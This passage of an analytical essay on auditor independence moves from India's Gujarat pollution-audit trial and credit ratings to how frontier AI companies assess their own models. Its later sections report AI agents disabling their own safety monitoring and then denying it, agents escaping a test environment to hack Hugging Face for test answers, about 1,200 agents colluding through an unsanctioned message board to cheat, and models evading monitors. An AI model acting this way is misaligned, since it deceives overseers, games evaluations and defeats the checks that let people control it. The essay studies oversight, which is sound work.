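The comparison has two weaknesses. An audit firm could employ several teams, so it may have sent its more careful people to the plants where back-checks were likely. The researchers also measured honesty by the gap between audits and back-checks, but they had far fewer readings for this measure. The difference within firms remained, but it could have been due to chance (p = .12).

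Even so, assessor shopping alone can't easily explain the result. Plants under the old system could look for a lenient firm, but the firms they hired could report more strictly elsewhere. Shopping seems to have worked mainly by giving every firm a reason to be lenient.

### Bias or lying

Much of this misreporting was probably lying. The low price of the audits suggests that some auditors never took samples, so they can't have misread them. Auditors also gave most plants nearly the same figure. If they had measured the pollution and shaded the results out of bias, they would still have reported higher figures for dirtier plants.

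The auditors even made some clean plants look dirtier than they were. The back-checks found more very low particulate readings than the audits did, though an auditor biased towards the client would have been glad to report such readings. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring. Honest disagreement doesn't explain the results either, because two laboratories using the same method on the same chimney shouldn't differ so consistently about whether it exceeds the limit.

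This makes Gujarat different from the earlier experiments on auditors and forensic psychologists, in which people had to interpret ambiguous evidence. In Gujarat the law fixed the pollutants and the threshold, and the leniency entered through the measurements. The trial therefore provides little evidence about unconscious bias. Such bias could also have affected, for example, where an auditor stood or when he took the sample, but the researchers compared readings and had no record of what auditors believed.

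An auditor may know that a number is invented and still not feel that he is doing anything wrong. Since the regulator barely looked at the reports, he could easily have seen an audit as paperwork that a factory needed to stay open. That would be ethical fading, even though he was lying. Testing for it would have required asking auditors in both groups what they thought an audit was for.

The trial supports taking the choice of auditor away from the client, as the 1997 article on the impossibility of auditor independence recommended. It doesn't confirm that article's claim that the bias is unconscious, because auditors who lie to keep a client and auditors who favour a client without noticing should both report more accurately when the client no longer hires them.

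### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no supervision could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Back-checks would be a weak deterrent if clients still rewarded leniency. A randomly assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees couldn't afford to take the samples.

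Of the reforms, pay for accuracy has the most evidence of a separate effect. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while the other group's reports stayed flat. However, auditors also learned then how their first-year readings had scored, which may have made them more careful even without the money. The bonus wasn't essential for raising reported pollution, because the reformed group's reports were already higher in the first season.

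Back-checks may also work without the other changes. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a reading checked at one of these plants became more accurate at others, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it counts against the idea that supervision is futile as long as the client pays.

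Back-checks suit pollution unusually well because a second person can measure the same chimney ten days later. Anyone back-checking Andersen's treatment of the Raptors would have had to make their own judgement, which an audit team can dismiss more easily than a laboratory result.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. But almost all of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

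The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold.

The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between half and two-thirds of its original size. They think these readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

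Increasing government inspections achieved less than the audit reform. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, a 2013 report to the trial's funder, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a parallel experiment that raised inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. That analysis was preliminary, but the fuller version the team published in 2018 was no more encouraging.

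A blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) doubted that the long and expensive audit trial was needed to show that auditors do better when the firms they audit don't choose and pay them. He called the old system a "straw-man", but accepted that the study helped overcome resistance inside the regulator. It was predictable that the reform would help, but not by how much. His criticism matters more for anyone applying the result elsewhere. In a market where auditors mostly do take their measurements, there is less false reporting to remove, so the same reform would probably achieve less.

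### Who pays for credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that this arrangement affects the rating.

John Griffin and Dragon Tang compared two teams at one rating agency that both judged bonds backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that assigned them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, differences in company-wide standards can't explain the gap. But analysts weren't randomly assigned to the teams, and the monitoring team may have had newer information.

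Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake with the company. A difference in methods alone should not have made the gap grow with the money involved. Pay appears to matter more here than in the 2010 laboratory experiments, where the stakes were a few dollars. Neither study shows whether analysts knew they were being generous.

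The US Senate tried to break this link after many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the financial crisis. In May 2010 it voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to create a board, overseen by the SEC, that would choose the agency that gave each new security of this kind its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for these ratings, but they could no longer have shopped for a lenient agency.

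The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. Its staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never set up the board, and issuers still choose their agencies.

Opponents worried that investors would treat an assigned rating as having the government's approval, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality. Gujarat addressed the second worry by paying auditors for accuracy, but accuracy is harder to reward in ratings. A back-check on a chimney takes days, whereas a bond may not default for years, and even a good rating can precede a default.

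### What Gujarat adopted, and what India did next

Gujarat made the change permanent. The regulator issued new rules on 23 January 2015, according to the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which had funded the trial. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose them. An April 2020 order, summarised in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020), shows that random allocation was still in use then.

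India's national government followed in August 2025 with its Environment Audit Rules, published by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025).

| Part of the trial | Gujarat's scheme from 2015 | National rules of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Yes, by software | Yes, though another clause allows a project's owner to assign an audit |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Fixed fee, which the plant pays | Left to later guidelines |
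| Back-checks | Yes, by academic auditors | Not among the supervising agency's listed duties |
| Pay for accuracy | Not among the researchers' recommendations | Left to later guidelines |

Having the plant pay a fixed fee is probably a small compromise, as long as it can't withhold the money or change the auditor. The national clause on project owners is a bigger risk. It may cover only voluntary audits, but if owners can use it for compulsory ones, they can shop for auditors again. Debadityo Sinha of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy warned in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) that the new industry of auditors could become "pliant to industry or government pressures" if its supervising agency isn't independent. The environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, said in June 2026 that the process and rules for the audits were complete,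 according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

Gujarat's experience since 2015 suggests that choosing auditors fairly isn't enough. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined audit reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. According to the CAG's *Other important issues* (2022), the pollution figures in those reports didn't match those from government inspections and continuous monitors. The CAG doesn't say whether the auditors' figures were higher or lower, so the mismatch isn't evidence that auditors were favouring the plants again.

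The CAG's other complaints concern neglect. Only six of the 26 reports estimated a plant's total emissions, five of those six did so incorrectly, and the regulator hadn't queried any of this. The public couldn't read the reports. The CAG concluded that this defeated the scheme's purpose, which is harsh, given that the scheme was checking whether concentrations were within the limits. The regulator was also short of people to read the reports. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018, while the number of plants the regulator supervised kept growing.

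### Later tests of the idea

There doesn't seem to have been a second trial of the full package. The closest parallel is a 2011 Italian law that stopped towns from choosing their own auditors and had officials draw them by lot. The change reached towns at different times, so the economist Silvia Vannutelli could compare towns that had switched with those still waiting. Towns with randomly drawn auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt. This suggests that how auditors are chosen matters even when the work involves judging accounts, though Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits.

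The Gujarat researchers later tested two related ideas, in trials that did not vary who chose or paid an auditor. In Surat, a randomly chosen group of factories had to hold tradable permits for their particulate emissions, which devices in their chimneys measured continuously. J-PAL reports that these factories cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with others that had the same devices but no permit market. In Maharashtra, the researchers tested public star ratings based on government measurements. In the pilot, rated plants were more likely to receive a legal warning from the regulator.

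## AI developers assessing the risks of their own models

Gujarat's reform worked by separating auditors from the factories they audited. Developers and assessors are much less separate at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable AI models. The same company trains a model, defines what would make it dangerous, runs most of the tests, writes the report and decides whether to release it.

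### How a company decides to release a model

The process starts with a safety framework, a policy listing the catastrophes the company thinks its models could cause, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. For each one, the framework sets a capability threshold, meaning the abilities a model would need to make the catastrophe realistic, and the safeguards the company should have in place by the time a model reaches that threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

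The company then runs evaluations. Many of these are "rule-out" tests, which are easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that fails them almost certainly can't do the dangerous task, but one that passes may or may not be able to. Staff describe the results in a system card or risk report, and senior managers decide.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, which another internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decided which safeguards the model needed.

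These steps leave plenty of room for judgement. Some of Anthropic's choices were strict, such as testing several versions of the model and counting the highest score that any version achieved. Other choices are harder to interpret. In one trial, participants wrote virology protocols with a model's help, and Anthropic counted the critical failures in each.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures |
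|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |

Failures fell as the time limit rose, so the trial can't show whether Opus 4.6 was more or less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic mentions the different time limits beside the results, but in its summary, more than 160 pages earlier, it says only that Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The omission probably didn't affect the decision, because Anthropic treated anything above 1.8 failures as safely short of the threshold. It is still a small example of a developer leaving a qualification out of the part most people read.

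Investors, executives and the many employees who own shares gain from a prompt release, and the testers work alongside colleagues who are waiting for their results. But the testers would also take much of the blame if they missed a serious danger, and news that a model is almost dangerously capable can be good advertising. The most convenient finding is therefore often that a model is extremely capable but just below the danger threshold.

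### Asking sixteen members of staff

Anthropic found roughly this when it assessed Opus 4.6 against one threshold, AI R&D-4. A model crosses that threshold if it can do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Such a model might speed up AI development faster than the company could check its safety.

Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests Anthropic had designed to rule this out. In one, it used an experimental set-up to make code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimated that even a 300-fold improvement would take a human expert 40 hours. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, so Anthropic needed other evidence and relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

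In the survey, Anthropic asked 16 people whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the last five, several of whom had said other things that seemed inconsistent with their answers. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or were more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. In its summary, Anthropic reported the result as 0 out of 16.

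METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined the survey a few weeks later. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems:

- The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 out of 16.
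- The table with the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months, which may have suggested the expected answer.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk.
- One of those five never directly answered the question again, so it was inaccurate to say that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

The selective follow-up shows how motivated reasoning could work. Some of the five may well have misread the question, but some of the other eleven may have too, and nobody followed up with them. Correcting only the errors in one direction biases the result in the other, even if every correction is right.

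Anthropic had also changed whom it surveyed. Earlier surveys focused on heavy users of its models, while this one deliberately included people from general research and infrastructure. Anthropic explains that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. Both points are reasonable, but the change also produced lower estimates of how much the model helped.

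Deliberate misreporting is unlikely, because Anthropic published the original split of 11, 3 and 2 and showed METR the questions. There is also no sign that it picked participants for their scepticism. The evidence fits both honest disagreement about a vague threshold and unconscious bias, and the survey can't distinguish between them.

Anthropic also had less motive than it seems to conclude that its model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required a certain level of security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic wrote a report of that kind anyway because it was unsure about the threshold. It called its argument "more tenuous than for any previous model", which it would be unlikely to write if its aim were to reassure people.

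METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of research. The survey therefore produced a softened finding even though the conclusion was probably right. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* similarly calls the release correct but warns that Anthropic's process was breaking down.

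A less leading survey would be easy to run. METR recommends neutral wording, more participants, and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. Anthropic could also have someone outside the project who doesn't know how participants answered follow up with a random selection of them.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

Later that February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes the original version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic planned to do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

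Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

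Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, offered another reason in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing some thresholds would have forced a very expensive slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but his belief can't settle the question, since people would hold it whether or not the pressure had affected them.

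If a finding can halt a company's business, the people making it have a strong reason to avoid it. Removing that penalty should make honest findings easier, but it also makes the findings matter less. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was likely to act on a bad result. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, have outsiders review them. Embarrassment from these reports and reviews may replace the old penalty, though probably not fully.

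Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Whether it did depends partly on how firm the original commitment was, which is a separate question from whether anyone's judgement was biased. A company can break a promise for good reasons, or keep one by persuading itself that the conditions for acting haven't arisen. Anthropic said it could have defined the safeguards for its higher levels in a way that made them easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy. Doing that quietly would have been closer to what happened at Brumadinho.

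### Which way the rules moved

A single revision says little about bias, so it helps to look at several. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its changes.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Evaluations due every six months, not three, after Anthropic finished one round three days late | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter |
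| May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the threats that its "ASL-3" security must withstand | Looser |
| February 2026 | Commitment to pause dropped, risk reports added | Looser on action, stricter on disclosure |
| Early April 2026 | Threshold for faster AI progress clarified | Narrower |
| Late April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |

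The May 2025 change has the most awkward timing, because Anthropic dropped skilled insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers just before activating its ASL-3 protections that month. This resembles leaving the oldest tanks out of an inspection. But stopping a skilled insider is very hard, and a company may learn what is feasible only when it tries to meet a standard.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress refers to progress in what AI systems can do, not to researchers' productivity. In the February survey, the median participant had estimated that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. If the threshold referred to productivity, half the participants would already have reported reaching it. However, Anthropic's reading fits the original wording better, and METR doubts that people can estimate such effects accurately.

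The log therefore shows several convenient changes, each with a plausible reason, and some inconvenient ones, rather than a steady loosening of the rules. Bias and honest revision would produce changes at much the same times, because people notice a rule's faults when it is about to restrict them, so the record isn't enough to distinguish them. One safeguard would be to apply a loosened rule only to models that the company hasn't started testing, so that nobody could rewrite a threshold with a particular result in mind.

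OpenAI and Google also revised their frameworks in 2025, adding language that lets them take account of what rivals do. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and in September Google added harmful manipulation to its own. Because the two companies faced similar commercial pressure, honest disagreement explains these opposite changes more easily than a shared bias towards shorter lists of dangers.

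### Disputes about what a rule required

Companies can also keep a rule unchanged but interpret it leniently. Gallagher describes three disputes over such interpretations. Her article draws on tracking by the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' promises, so it presents the critics' case, but it includes the companies' replies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework this classification required safeguards against the model acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. On that reading, the lack of a test became a reason to treat the safeguards as unnecessary. Thiokol's managers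 reasoned similarly when they treated inconclusive data about cold O-rings as permission to launch.

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". That same month it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on a problem. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, and Gallagher compares this with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. A comparison with the earlier Deep Think is fairer and still shows a large increase, since that version scored 45.1% according to the results Anthropic published for rival models.

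A Google spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the Deep Think update, then added that Google had run further tests and found it safe. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, the first answer was misleading, but her evidence doesn't show whether the spokesperson knew that. Google may have done all the necessary testing and simply been slow to publish it.

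xAI's framework had the clearest rule, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. Many of Gujarat's false readings also fell just below the limit, but one score can't establish a pattern, and xAI may have trained the later model to lie less.

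None of these disputes is good evidence of unconscious bias. The companies knew their own rules, as did some of their critics, so the argument was about how to interpret them. A neutral party could have settled it before release, but none had the authority.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted rigour closer to that of a nuclear plant. He also told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*,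 2026).

His main argument was that OpenAI's method of releasing models, finding problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that these failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security and slows down when necessary.

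Robinson knew the reports better than almost anyone, so his view deserves weight. His complaint, as news outlets reported it, was about speed and culture rather than a particular finding that someone had softened. It is equally consistent with ethical fading, in which people working towards a launch date gradually come to treat safety as one more item on a schedule, and with an open disagreement about acceptable risk, in which everyone sees the moral question but answers it differently. OpenAI can reasonably argue that some problems appear only once a model is in use. That argument is weaker when a failure could be catastrophic, because there may be no chance to fix it afterwards.

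Robinson was one of many people to leave. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four others responsible for safety, alignment or ethics who had left or were leaving by August. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had earlier closed or lost three safety-related teams, in May 2024, October 2024 and February 2026. Jan Leike, who co-led the first, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

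A company whose assessors are its own staff can't shop for an assessor in the usual way, but it can get a similar result if strict people leave and lenient ones stay. OpenAI's structure also changed that summer. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, its safety teams moved under a vice president who answers to the chief research officer, the person responsible for building models quickly. A memo announcing the change said "release cycles have come down greatly", which increased the demands on safety staff.

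That is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI wanted lenient assessors. People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, and moving safety closer to research can help safety staff catch problems earlier. Gizmodo reported that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems in the reshuffle. Two months later, she defended a decision not to release a model.

### The model that OpenAI held back

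OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) sets this delay beside Robinson's criticism, and the two support opposite conclusions about the company's culture.

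Shelving a flagship model costs a great deal of money, so OpenAI's choice to do so is strong evidence that its tests can change a decision. It also counts against the idea that the safety reports are a formality. It is weaker evidence about marginal cases. Motivated reasoning depends on having a respectable argument, and releasing a plainly more deceptive model would have been hard to defend. A model that only just fails is a harder test because releasing it would be easier to justify.

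OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. In July some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. A company has more reason than usual to be careful just after such an accident, as audit firms did after Enron. A launch delayed in a year without one would be better evidence of OpenAI's normal standards.

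### Bad news that companies publish

OpenAI's disclosure of the July break-in is part of the counter-evidence, though OpenAI would have struggled to keep it quiet because Hugging Face had noticed suspicious activity. Anthropic's disclosure soon afterwards is stronger evidence. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched its own records and found three earlier break-ins at other companies, which its models had carried out after a contractor mistakenly gave a test environment internet access. Nobody had noticed these break-ins at the time, so a company mainly interested in looking safe could have stopped searching or said nothing.

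Anthropic has also published unflattering results about its models. Its report on Opus 4.6 says that the model sometimes took risky actions without asking permission and had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. In 2024 the company listed several ways it had failed to follow its own policy, including running tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

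Andersen and TÜV SÜD made no comparable admissions before they were caught, so deliberate concealment is a poor general explanation of how AI developers report risk. The developers' reports could still be biased, because a company can admit a fault and still misjudge its size. The agents who valued E-Settle, for instance, admitted to only part of their bias. Anthropic concluded that all its lapses in 2024 posed minimal risk, which may be true, but it was assessing its own lapses.

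Freedman and Hadfield point out that the public also has no way to know what companies haven't disclosed. A company that publishes ten failures could be unusually candid, or it could have found a hundred. Freedman and Hadfield favour licensed outside verifiers, an idea Hadfield helped develop, so they have a position to defend, but their point holds whatever remedy one prefers.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

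OpenAI's disclosure of October 2026 shows how much the wording of bad news can matter. OpenAI described two cases in which agents, AI models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both cases arose during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe.

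OpenAI suggested that the cause might be "benign" over-persistence. An agent might be so focused on finishing a task that it removes whatever is in the way, including a monitor, without aiming to escape oversight. The company also said it had no satisfying explanation.

"Benign" describes the agent's possible motive, but a reader could easily take it to describe the effect as well. A disabled monitor misses the same things whatever the motive, and euphemism is one of Tenbrunsel and Messick's routes to ethical fading. Still, the benign explanation is a serious hypothesis, and OpenAI published the facts that count against it. The false denial is the hardest of these to reconcile with it, because persistence explains why an agent would remove an obstacle but not why it would then deny doing so, unless it had lost track of its own actions.

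Nothing in the disclosure gives reason to suspect deliberate misreporting. Bias could have affected which explanation OpenAI mentioned and how severe it judged the cases to be, but a single announcement isn't enough evidence to tell. Experiments could test the explanation. If over-persistence is the cause, agents should leave a monitor alone when it doesn't interfere with their task, and should usually admit to disabling it when it does. If OpenAI stated those predictions before running the tests, it would have less freedom to interpret the results in its own favor.

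### An internal auditor who reports to the board

Many of the weak points in these episodes are inside companies, where outsiders can't easily see them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes addressing this with internal audit, which banks and listed companies already use. An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board of directors instead of to the managers it is checking. The proposal builds on earlier work by Jonas Schuett.

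Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things the team could audit. It could check the models themselves, for example whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. It could check the systems around the models, such as security and monitoring. Or it could check governance, meaning who decides on a release and who can overrule that decision. The researchers expect audits of models to be the most direct, but also the most expensive and disruptive, and the quickest to go out of date. Audits of governance are cheaper and last longer.

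Governance audits are also best suited to catching softened findings. An internal auditor could have compared the 16 original survey answers with the published result of 0 out of 16, and asked why nobody had contacted the other 11 people. None of that requires special knowledge of AI. The auditor could also check whether a company wrote its threshold before or after seeing the result.

Existing arrangements fall short of this. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report breaches anonymously, but the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared responsibility for the decisions staff might be complaining about. Anthropic came closer in April 2026, when it decided to give its trust regular briefings and the power to request outside reviews. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI moves in the same direction by requiring companies that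 sign it to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they handle serious risks adequately.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that frontier companies release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would miss two launches out of three. They suggest auditing different things at different intervals, with quick reviews when necessary. Access is also a problem, because the more an auditor can see, the more secrets could leak. They think a permanent head of audit inside the company, supported by outside specialists, would strike a reasonable balance.

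Independence is harder to arrange because internal auditors are still employees, with colleagues, careers and often shares in the company. Reporting to the board frees them from their immediate managers but not from the company's interest in launching a model, which the directors may share. Enron also had internal auditing, which it outsourced to Andersen for a time. The proposal would be stronger if the board alone could hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit, and if auditors held no shares in the company.

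Gomez and colleagues base their case on professional standards and earlier research rather than a trial at an AI company, so nobody knows how much an audit team would help. The team would also need a way to affect the decision, which Andersen's specialists lacked. An AI company could provide one by requiring its board to answer the head of audit's objections in writing before a model is released.

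## Outside evaluators of AI and who appoints them

AI companies also let outsiders, who have more distance than internal auditors, test their models and review their safety reports. In late 2026 this still happens mostly by invitation. The developer picks the evaluator, agrees with it on which questions to study, and decides what it may see. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also test models, largely by agreement with the developers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

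METR does much of this work. According to its own list, between September and November 2026 it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report. One of its staff and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so unlike Andersen and TÜV SÜD, it doesn't need fees from the companies it assesses, though it does need their permission.

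Developers' power over what METR publishes varies by project. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed its report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. For a later report on the risk of AI agents causing harm inside AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. The second arrangement is much safer because a company that doesn't have to approve the whole text can block a conclusion it dislikes only where the text reveals confidential information.

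### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published the results in late August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings and the terms of the investigation, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* covers both in more detail.

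| | Terms of the investigation |
|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators | OpenAI |
| Who paid | METR took no fee, but OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models it used |
| Time on site | Six days |
| Period studied | Mostly 7 to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI |
| Evidence | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Editing | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

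The findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, and their wording does not look softened. The scope is a bigger concern, because the agreement left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had spread and how well OpenAI had investigated it. It also excluded most of what happened before and after that week in July. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and that on 19 July they took over part of OpenAI's own evaluation systems. According to noze, no outsider has investigated the events of 19 July. METR says it has indications that the agents compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after the period it studied.

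An accurate account of one week can therefore make the whole episode seem milder than it was, just as a sound inspection of eight tanks doesn't show the condition of the other four. Unlike TÜV SÜD's certificate, METR's account openly lists the exclusions, so a careful reader won't be misled.

It is hard to tell why OpenAI drew the limits where it did. Some may have protected trade secrets. METR couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of the activity, but OpenAI said that its own researchers could no longer use it either. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had planned only a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice when the data was inadequate. A company intent on hiding something would probably not have done that. In September, Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had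 restricted any information.

Because the visits were short, METR also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts. METR estimated that this used about $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's usual prices. It mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, and METR wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis.

As one LessWrong reader pointed out, METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. An investigator who hopes to be invited back may choose a gentler word, or not insist on seeing another week of data, without thinking of it as a favour. The same reader also argued that the result could not be called independent "in any sense", which goes too far. METR reached its own conclusions and stated that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to those conclusions.

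There is no evidence that METR did this. By October it was back at OpenAI testing the monitoring system, so it doesn't seem to have lost access over its August report. That is encouraging, but one good experience may not reassure a smaller evaluator with less of a reputation. As far as the emails show, Vale's inspectors worried about losing their contracts before anyone had threatened them.

### Rules that would make evaluators independent

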